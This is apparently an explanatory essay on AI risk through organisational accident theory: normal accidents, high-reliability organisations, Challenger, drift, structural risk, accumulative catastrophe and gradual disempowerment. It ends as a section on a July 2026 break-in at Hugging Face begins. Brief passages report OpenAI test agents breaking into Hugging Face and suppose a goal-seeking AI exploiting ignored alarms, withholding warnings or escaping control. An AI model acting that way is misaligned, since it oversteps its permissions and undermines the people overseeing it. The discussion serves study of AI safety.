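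Barrett and colleagues suggest that STPA could be useful even if nobody can control an advanced AI system, because a failed attempt to design adequate controls would warn developers not to build it. But the developers would have to recognise that the controls were inadequate. If they underestimated what the system could do, they might draw a control structure that looked safe and build the system anyway.

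## Accidents as products of organisations

An organisation can design good controls and then let them weaken through haste, habit or a reluctance to hear bad news. Sociologists and safety researchers have studied how this happened at nuclear power stations, at NASA and in the armed forces. They disagree about whether good management can prevent accidents in very complicated systems. People who work on AI also disagree about how much of this research applies to a technology that may make plans of its own.

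### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but staff had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed whether the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The operators concluded from another instrument that the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

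Perrow argued that accidents like this are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, where one event leads to the next with little time or room to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

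A system can have one property without the other. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow contrasts a dam, where nobody can isolate a failed part, with a university, which can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Complex interactions | Nuclear power station | University |
| Simple interactions | Dam | Assembly line |

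Only the nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and managing one property conflicts with managing the other. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that giving local staff more freedom loosens the coupling but makes the system more complex, while central control does the reverse.

### Safeguards that add complexity

A new safeguard is also a new part that can interact with the others. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit partly melted because a metal plate had come loose and blocked the flow of coolant. The designers had added the plate as a safety measure.

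This can limit the value of safeguards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has a 2% chance per year of a serious accident from known causes, and that each new safeguard halves that chance but adds 0.2 percentage points of risk from unforeseen interactions.

| Safeguards added | Risk from known causes | Risk from unforeseen interactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
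| 2 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.6% | 0.85% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 0.8% | 0.93% |

The fourth safeguard makes the plant more dangerous. An engineer who counted only known causes would still add it, because that column keeps falling.

Perrow's critics think engineers can keep the unforeseen risk small. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* calls Perrow's theory unnecessarily pessimistic and proposes a systems approach instead. Kroll and colleagues agree with Leveson, who developed STAMP, that extra controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. They prefer redesigns that remove a hazard, because these can reduce both risk and complexity.

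### Organisations with few accidents

High-reliability theory began with the observation that some organisations, such as air traffic control services and aircraft carrier crews, run complex and tightly coupled systems for long periods with very few major accidents. This seems to contradict Perrow. Researchers looked for what these organisations had in common. Williams and Yampolskiy list redundancy, constant training (often in simulators), alertness to possible accidents and only limited learning by trial and error.

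These organisations deal with Perrow's conflict between local freedom and central control by using both. Managers set goals and safety rules for everyone, but the people closest to a problem can act on it. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who sees something dangerous on the deck can stop a landing.

Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that when AI is used in high-risk settings, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. On this view, a hospital with a very accurate surgical robot would still need staff who looked for early signs of trouble and had the authority to stop an operation.

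### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. The weapons were a hard case for Perrow's theory because the armed forces had strict discipline and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion or a war. Sagan searched the records for near misses.

One false alarm occurred in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to trigger the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts, so they believed a war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

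Another case involved a safeguard against false alarms. American bombers flew near a radar station in Thule, Greenland, so that if the station went silent, a crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. In 1968 a bomber on this duty, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed a few miles from the station. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, the station and the bomber might both have gone silent, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

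Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted normal accident theory better, and found that the armed forces often played down near misses or took them as proof that the safeguards worked, so they learned less than they could have. Defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that something stopped each chain of events. But the officer in Wisconsin had to improvise, so that case is weak evidence that the system would have stopped the next false alarm.

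### How organisations drift towards danger

Perrow did not think every disaster was a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he concluded that the Chernobyl disaster, the Bhopal chemical leak and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger involved serious management failures and were not inevitable.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers found damaged seals after several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Each time, they studied the problem, decided there was enough safety margin and approved the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure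 from their own standards because it has no immediate bad consequences.

A run of successes can be poor evidence of safety. The space shuttle programme flew 24 missions without a disaster before losing Challenger on the 25th. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be about 38% (0.96²⁴).

The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The discussion had focused on flights with damaged seals, which included both warm and cold launches, so temperature seemed to matter little. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also counted the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on all four flights with seals at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 with seals at 66°F (19°C) or above.

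In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account of drift. In his model, an organisation works within three boundaries: if it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can manage; and if it crosses the third, it has accidents. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, and both pressures move the organisation towards the accident boundary. Managers and staff see the budget and feel the workload every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it. Layers of defence can hide it further, because when someone skips one safeguard, the others usually prevent any harm.

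The invented company with the database agent could drift in this way. At first, an employee might read every command before approving it. After hundreds of harmless commands, the employee would start to skim them, and eventually the company might approve them automatically to save time. Nobody would have decided to run the agent unsupervised, and the backups would hide the effects of small mistakes.

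Drift also offers a way to reconcile normal accident theory with high-reliability theory. Williams and Yampolskiy describe research in which high-reliability theory explains the years when an organisation keeps to its procedures. Staff then gradually find local shortcuts, which work while there is plenty of slack. When an emergency suddenly requires close coordination, staff are no longer prepared for it, and a normal accident can follow.

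### AI and tight coupling

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in 2018. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises his reasons for expecting normal accidents: AI systems are complex and opaque, they interact very quickly, and their designers are racing one another and have several goals besides safety. Under this theory, developers could reduce the risk by making AI easier to understand, limiting its use in essential services, or restricting its speed or freedom to act.

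Speed is the clearest link between automation and tight coupling. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains that automation reduces the time people have to see what is happening and intervene. It gives the example of a software fault that disabled the navigation and some of the fuel and communication systems of eight F-22 fighter jets as they crossed the International Date Line in 2007.

A company can loosen the coupling. If it delayed every large deletion by 24 hours, staff would have time to cancel any made by mistake. This would slow the agent's work, and, as the Google outage showed, a delay helps only if somebody knows about the pending change.

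Reducing complexity is harder. Williams and Yampolskiy support tools that explain an AI system's behaviour, but warn that a misleading explanation can be worse than none. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges that disagreed added to the operators' confusion.

They also examined 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight. That supported their focus in 2021 on accidents, but it is weak evidence about newer AI agents, which can do much more without supervision. A count of reported incidents also does not measure how severe a future attack could be.

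### Three lessons from past disasters

Kroll and colleagues named *Unsafe at any AUC* after Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. The paper argues that disasters are not usually freak events. In many cases, people knew about the danger but their organisations did not act. Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons that they think the AI industry has not learned, including these three.

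Constant rush uses up safety margins. Before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, Soviet leaders pressed for nuclear power stations to be built faster, and the industry ignored design flaws. On the day of the accident, staff postponed a safety test until late at night because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their production quotas. The late shift did not recognise that the reactor was in a dangerous state. Kroll and colleagues see a similar danger in talk of an "AI race" and in companies that release trial versions of products that other businesses then depend on.

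**People hide bad news.** When a test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, the bank changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and customers rushed to withdraw their money. An AI company could make the same mistake if it treated research on harm mainly as a problem for its lawyers and publicists.

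Organisations push responsibility onto operators. In 2018 an automated Uber car failed to recognise a woman crossing the road with a bicycle, and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. People who only monitor a machine tend to lose concentration, so the driver was a poor backup. A "human in the loop" of an AI system can likewise be blamed for harm they were unable to prevent.

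Chernobyl also shows how much the explanation of an accident depends on who investigates it. Reason held that the operators broke plant rules. Kroll and colleagues put more weight on the engineering culture and the design, and report that the operators insisted they had followed procedures.

All these cases are disasters, and the paper does not compare the organisations involved with the many others that rush their work without causing a disaster. The cases therefore show how haste or secrecy can contribute to an accident, but not how much they raise the risk.

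Appointing an official critic may not help much. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which people assigned to argue the other side had limited influence because the others knew they were only playing a role. The engineers who warned about Challenger were sincere but had no power to stop the launch. The paper therefore recommends deciding in advance which concerns will halt a project.

Large internet companies already do something similar with an "error budget". If a company promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. After that, engineers can delay new features until the service is reliable again. Executives can often overrule them, but companies deliberately make this difficult and require the executives to review the decision afterwards. Kroll and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary safety practices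 can be applied to software. They acknowledge that an error budget allows some failures, whereas safety engineering tries to prevent the harm entirely. Although an AI company could not set a monthly budget for catastrophes, it could set one for near misses, such as agents getting past a restriction.

### Technical and sociotechnical remedies

How people frame a risk affects which remedies they consider. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute contrasts a technical frame, which focuses on the AI model, with a sociotechnical one, which also includes the people, organisations and laws around it. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, which killed nearly 1,400 people, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. The system addressed the broken levee but not the weak public services that also contributed to the deaths.

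The paper's main example is sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. AI has made such images much easier to produce.

| Place to intervene | Who could act | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies that compile datasets, with help from victims' groups | Remove abusive images |
| AI model | Developers | Test the model and filter what it produces |
| Distribution | Websites and search engines | Take images down and hide copies |
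| Money | Payment companies | Refuse to serve businesses that sell the images |
| Law | Legislators | Let victims sue and require websites to act on their complaints |

Someone using the technical frame might stop after the first two rows. The other measures also work against real photographs and images from models without filters. The paper recommends that policymakers start with a harm and work backwards, and that they involve groups with expertise and independence that developers lack.

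The same method could help with some catastrophic risks. Working back from an engineered pandemic, for example, would lead to companies that sell synthetic DNA as well as to AI developers. The method is less suited to harms that nobody has anticipated. The paper also advises organisations deploying AI to assess the risks of particular uses rather than the full range of possible risks. This advice would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

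### Could AI companies police one another?

Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) argues that AI companies are hostages of one another. If one releases a dangerous model, its rivals may feel they have to follow. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but wants companies to act sooner, and cites the nuclear industry as an example of successful self-regulation.

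After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit that inspects plants and shares lessons between them. The companies had a strong common interest because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The American think tank CNAS (2025) warns that one large AI disaster could similarly damage trust in the AI industry.

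But many electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to each other. AI companies compete directly, and sharing a safety lesson may reveal how a valuable model works. They also have less reason to cooperate if each expects a rival's accident to bring it more business. Even in the nuclear industry, some new reactor companies have avoided requests to join the institute, according to Futurism. Kroll and colleagues argue that self-regulation needs outside pressure, including penalties for ignoring known hazards and protection for employees who report them.

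### Do these lessons apply to advanced AI?

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes AI as the latest in a line of technologies that includes aviation, nuclear power and medicines. The three older technologies each developed their own safety science, but all came to rely on backup systems, continuous monitoring, and rules that change as evidence accumulates.

Kasirzadeh and a colleague also reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical safeguards. This shows that much of the field already resembles ordinary safety research. The review probably understates interest in extinction, because many of the writers most worried about it publish on websites rather than in journals. The number of papers on a risk also doesn't measure how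 large the risk is.

People who worry about superintelligence object that aviation became safe because investigators studied each crash and the industry changed its aircraft and procedures, which nobody could do after human extinction. Kasirzadeh accepts that AI presents fundamentally different challenges, but replies that standards can still develop step by step, as early aircraft inspections did.

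High-reliability theory provides a better reply, because it concerns organisations that must learn without ever having their worst possible accident. People could learn from the false alarm in Wisconsin without an accidental nuclear war. AI companies can also study near misses and rehearse emergencies. But an aircraft carrier's crew practises nearly the same landing thousands of times, while AI models change so quickly that a near miss with one may reveal little about the next. Sagan also found that organisations can have many near misses and still draw the wrong conclusions.

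The other objection is that reactors and aircraft do not make plans. An AI system with goals of its own might notice that staff ignore a certain alarm, or that managers dislike certain reports, and take advantage. Supporters of the organisational approach can answer that armies and banks already face opponents who plan, and that an organisation which investigates every alarm would be harder to exploit. They can add that people still decide whether to train, release or shut down a system. But good management cannot replace a method for finding out what a system's goals are.

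Much of this dispute depends on how often people would get a recognisable warning that a system is dangerous. Suppose a careless company acts on 30% of such warnings and a careful one on 90% (both numbers are invented). The table shows how often each would stop a dangerous system in time.

| | Careless company | Careful company |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings appear in 80% of cases | 24% | 72% |
| Warnings appear in 10% of cases | 3% | 9% |

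The careful company is three times as likely as the careless one to avoid a disaster, whether warnings are common or rare. If warnings are common, the careless company has a disaster 76% of the time and the careful one 28%, so better management prevents about 63% of the disasters. If warnings are rare, even the careful company has a disaster 91% of the time. Past industrial disasters usually had warnings, but we can't infer from them how often a deceptive AI system would provide one.

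### Is AI safety a branch of engineering?

This disagreement also affects who counts as an expert. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) criticise two definitions of the field, one that limits it to catastrophic risks from future systems and another that makes it a branch of safety engineering. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever its methods or the size of the harm.

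They argue that a definition should explain why the field's main kinds of research belong together. Most technical work on AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it applies to both small and large harms. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training data contained similar material. A definition limited to catastrophe would separate these problems, even though they have the same cause.

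The engineering definition excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, because that work doesn't use an engineer's methods, even though the question is central to AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also say that harm from autonomous AI agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They therefore disagree with Kroll and colleagues, who reject questions about risk from hypothetical future systems, and with anyone who would reserve the term "AI safety" for extinction risk.

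They also argue, on practical grounds, that a research community that chose projects only by how much harm they were likely to prevent should do better than one that automatically favoured catastrophes or engineering. They add that a narrow focus on future catastrophes could let companies talk about safety while resisting rules on their present products. They want AI companies to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want research on both kinds of harm to appear at the same conferences.

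The practical argument assumes that people can compare the projects fairly. Researchers can measure whether a new filter reduces hate speech, but not whether an essay on power-seeking reduces the chance of extinction. A community that claimed to judge everything on merit might therefore come to favour work with measurable results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophe would still receive priority if it had more merit, though they suspect it does not. Someone who gives extinction a 20% probability would expect it to have more merit under the same definition.

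## Gradual and cascading catastrophe

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to study small and large harms from AI together, partly because many small harms might combine into a catastrophe. People can miss this possibility if they divide AI risks into misuse and accidents, as many do. Misuse is when someone uses AI to cause harm, for example by making a weapon. An accident is when an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car misreading the road.

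### Misuse, accident and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argues that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structure, meaning the incentives and circumstances that shape how people act. A technology can change these for the worse even if it works as designed and nobody misuses it. Before the First World War, European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this pressure helped to start and widen the war, even though the railways worked as planned.

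AI could put similar pressure on states with nuclear weapons. If AI helped a state's rivals find its hidden submarines and missile launchers, the state might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. AI would then make war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Existing incentives also affect how people build AI. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the Uber car that killed a woman in 2018 detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project. Other engineers under the same pressure might have made the same choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to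 ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a separate category. On this view, nobody can say what share of AI risk is "structural", because incentives also contribute to accidents and misuse. One of its writers later found this framing too abstract and preferred to say that harm comes from bad intentions, incompetence, incentives or a mixture.

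Other classifications have more categories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes four sources of risk: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and people's autonomy.

| Example | Misuse or accident? | Hendrycks and colleagues | International AI Safety Report |
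|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist uses AI to design a pathogen | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use |
| A company ignores its staff's warnings and releases a faulty medical model | Accident | Organisational risk | Malfunction |
| An AI system escapes its developer's control | Accident | Rogue AI | Malfunction |
| Companies replace most of their workers because their rivals have done so | Neither | AI race | Systemic risk |

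The categories overlap. If the medical company released its model early to beat a competitor, the AI race would be a cause as well.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe results from one abrupt event, as in MIRI's account of superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes it to collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. Vredenburgh found that the four survival stories leave out accumulative catastrophe.

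Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made it almost impossible for people to agree on facts. Criminals break into homes through connected appliances, and governments watch their citizens constantly. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

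The cyberattack triggers the collapse, but the earlier harms leave society unable to recover. A country with trusted institutions and good backup supplies might have survived the same attack with a few days of disruption. Kasirzadeh describes the process as a disturbance that spreads through connected systems, grows as its effects reinforce each other, and eventually pushes the whole system past a critical threshold. A superintelligence could start this process alone by gaining access to every important system. In the accumulative version, many AI systems each disrupt one part of society, and the disruptions combine.

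One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local problem can quickly become global. It is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered and international connections also helped countries share research and vaccines.

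### Feedback, tipping points and cascades

Kasirzadeh's account uses ideas from systems theory, the study of how connected parts behave together. Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects that process. Reinforcing feedback strengthens a change. For example, a government might increase surveillance, meet resistance from citizens, and respond with still more surveillance. Balancing feedback restrains a change, as when an accident leads to stricter rules. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change has a large effect. A cascade is a series of failures in which each causes the next.

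A small example with invented numbers shows how a tipping point can lead to a cascade. Four data centres process a country's card payments. Each can handle 100 units of work and normally handles 70. If one fails, the other three share its work:

4 × 70 / 3 ≈ 93

They can cope. Suppose the company then saves money by letting the normal load rise to 80. If one centre fails now, the others each face

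4 × 80 / 3 ≈ 107

The three remaining centres overload, and the whole payment system stops. The tipping point is a normal load of 75 per centre, because when one of the four fails, each of the others must carry 4 × 75 / 3 = 100, its full capacity. Customers would notice no difference between a load of 70 and a load of 80 until a centre failed.

Failures can also spread to other kinds of system, since shops without payments may be unable to order food. Let r be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If r is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

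1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

| Further failures caused by each failure (r) | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | No limit except the number of systems |

Risk could accumulate without any incident. For example, if banks, hospitals and shops gradually came to rely on the same AI provider, the average number of further failures caused by each failure might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The same initial failure would then do five times as much damage.

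A good record is weak evidence of safety because a system past the tipping point could have one too. Suppose each failure causes an average of 1.1 further failures (r = 1.1), and the number varies randomly according to a Poisson distribution. About 82% of initial failures would still die out on their own, and the chance of five harmless incidents in a row would be 38%. This calculation leaves out balancing feedback, such as engineers quickly disconnecting failing systems, which would lower r during the crisis and might stop the cascade.

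### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a final shock. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought to function. If AI replaced most of that work, the institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power over them.

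In the United States, workers have long received about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink and companies would increasingly serve whoever controlled the remaining money. An employer that kept its workers on principle could lose its customers to cheaper rivals.

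Culture also depends on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such an ideology going with few human followers.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey orders, and human police can refuse. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools, which raises workers' output by $50 billion. With a 30% tax on output, the government gets $15 billion back, so the schools more than pay for themselves. If AI did most of the work and the schools raised output by only $10 billion, the government would get back $3 billion. Voters might still want good schools, but the government would have lost its financial reason to provide them. (These numbers are invented.)

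Kulveit and colleagues support this part of the argument by pointing to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but oil wealth does not always prevent democracy. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, though it was already one before it found oil.

Kulveit and colleagues warn of a problem with using one institution to correct another. If the state taxed AI to support people who had lost their jobs, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a difficulty for *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI and argues that governments should pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for the support people need, but it would also give governments an income that does not come from people's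 work.

This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Even if each system did exactly what its user asked, people as a whole could lose influence, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems is not enough. In the milder version, people remain rich but no longer decide much. In the extreme version, they cannot compete with AI systems for land and energy and struggle to meet basic needs.

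*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence. A country that automated its civil service but could vote to bring back human officials would not be permanently disempowered.

### Ownership, honest advisers and resistance

The podcast host Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, why people would not be safe if they owned the AI systems and received all the profits. Duvenaud thought trying to set up such protections was a great idea. However, ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone who lives only on investments may have nothing to fall back on. *Gradual Disempowerment* also mentions the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its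 strong initial position. The example shows that owning most of the wealth does not guarantee lasting power, but it only partly supports the idea that humans could lose power to machines, because the aristocrats lost theirs to other people.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI or a small group taking control. Its rough guess is that other versions are about a tenth as likely as those two dangers. Honest and competent AI advisers could warn people that they were losing influence and suggest how to keep it. The post also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish or incompetent.

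The factor of ten is a personal estimate. Honest advice also may not be enough when people compete. Two countries might both learn that automating their armies would weaken their citizens' influence, yet do it anyway because each fears the other. The outcome depends heavily on whether AI would also make it easier for rivals to reach and enforce agreements.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster without much opposition. Jedlička finds this unlikely because new technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Disempowerment also might not be global, because the European Union, with its stronger protection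 for workers, might cope with job losses better than the United States.

Jedlička writes that people who lose their jobs to AI might come into conflict with those whose jobs depend on it, and that fear of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress it. Jedlička's examples show that people are likely to resist, but not that they would succeed, and the Luddites did not stop the machines. Timing may matter most, because a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. This is also a problem for anyone who hopes to deal with disempowerment once it becomes obvious.

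### Systems, spread and failed defences

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Shahar Avin and colleagues classify catastrophes by which critical system is damaged, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. This scheme applies to both sudden and gradual disasters.

| | Attack on power grids | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Electricity, and the water, food and communications that depend on it | The institutions through which people influence the economy and the state |
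| Spread | Connected networks and shared software | Companies and states copy competitors that automate |
| Failed defence | Distrustful governments do not coordinate repairs | Workers and voters lose the power they would need to reverse the change |

The remedy depends on the answer. Separate networks would help contain the attack on the grids but would not affect competition between companies.

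Liu, Lauta and Maas's distinction between hazard, exposure and vulnerability also helps here. In the attack on the grids, the malware is the hazard, the hospitals that rely on the grid are exposed, and those without generators are vulnerable. In gradual disempowerment, it is hard to name a hazard, because each decision to use AI may be ordinary. Liu and colleagues argue that existential outcomes can come from a combination of processes that would not seem to deserve much attention on their own.

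*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk, gives the example of a pandemic that spreads through international trade. Governments respond by cutting transport, which combines with climate change to cause famine. If neither the disease nor the famine would have caused a collapse alone, ranking them as separate risks would miss the danger. Measures such as storing food could help whatever the first shock was, but they are harder to compare with spending on a particular hazard because nobody knows which combination of shocks they would prevent.

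### What evidence could count against it?

These models cover more routes to disaster than a list of dangerous capabilities does, but they are harder to prove wrong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of an accumulative catastrophe includes temporary recoveries, so several years of improvement would not contradict it. Someone can say that a small shock cascaded through a complex system if a collapse follows, or that the system absorbed it if not, so this kind of explanation does not predict which will happen.

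Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful, and replies that the complexity is realistic and that researchers can use it to work out what to monitor. This is a good reason to try to build detailed models, but it does not show that anyone can build one that works. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations but leaves open how to recognise that a system is approaching a threshold. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* goes further and says that such thresholds cannot be known. If that is true, nobody can test the claim that society is close to one.

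A model can be tested if it makes predictions in advance. The model of the four data centres predicts a total failure when the normal load is above 75 and none when it is below. For less well understood systems, researchers could measure how quickly they recover from faults. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described how some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If payment systems that once recovered from a fault in an hour began to take a day, that would suggest they were becoming fragile. Steady or faster recovery would count against this. However, some tipping points give no such warning, and the method needs long records of systems that do not change too much over the period recorded.

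### Attempts to measure lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators of human influence:

- AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital.
- The share of major company decisions made mainly by AI.
- The amount of money that AI systems spend without supervision.
- The proportion of popular culture that people create.
- The complexity of laws, as a rough measure of whether people can understand them.

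The traditional measure is the share of income that goes to workers. In official US figures, it has declined since about 2000, well before modern AI, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. A smaller share of income also does not necessarily mean less influence over the government.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a more personal kind of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, such as users acting against their own values. It suggests that if people working with AI outcompeted people working alone, even though their work reflected human values poorly, such work could make up more and more of the economy and culture. The paper treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and widespread than the personal kind, so counting worrying conversations would not measure it directly.

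Most of these indicators also lack a threshold that marks danger. Laws were becoming more complex long before modern AI, and a company's owners might let AI make most decisions while still being able to overrule every one. To show that disempowerment is permanent, researchers would need evidence that people could no longer reverse it, and the clearest test would be to try reversing it.

### Who is responsible for a gradual catastrophe?

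Laws that define catastrophe as harm from a single incident, as California's does, would not cover damage that builds up over years. Responsibility is also hard to assign when thousands of companies each contribute a little, because each can say, perhaps correctly, that its own restraint would have made no difference.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks calling a risk "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, he argues that the word "accident" doesn't suggest this, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes even though they call them accidents.

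The law has more categories than this. A reader of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed several between deliberate harm and pure accident. Someone may know that harm will be a side effect, know that it might be, or fail to see a risk they should have seen. Competition may explain why Uber's engineers turned off the brake, but a court could still ask whether they or their managers were reckless or negligent.

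Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe, and suggests a network of regulators for accumulative risks. Each regulator would monitor one sector and share what it finds, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread between banks. These regulators could require precautions without predicting which company would start a collapse. In the payments example, a rule that kept each data centre's normal load below 75 would be easy to check, and the company would be responsible for any breach even if no centre failed.

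## One incident explained by several models

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives people with different models of AI risk the same events to explain. Most of what the public knows about it comes from two investigations published on 26 August. OpenAI summarised its own in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published alongside a longer technical report. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, wrote the other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

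### The test and the break-in

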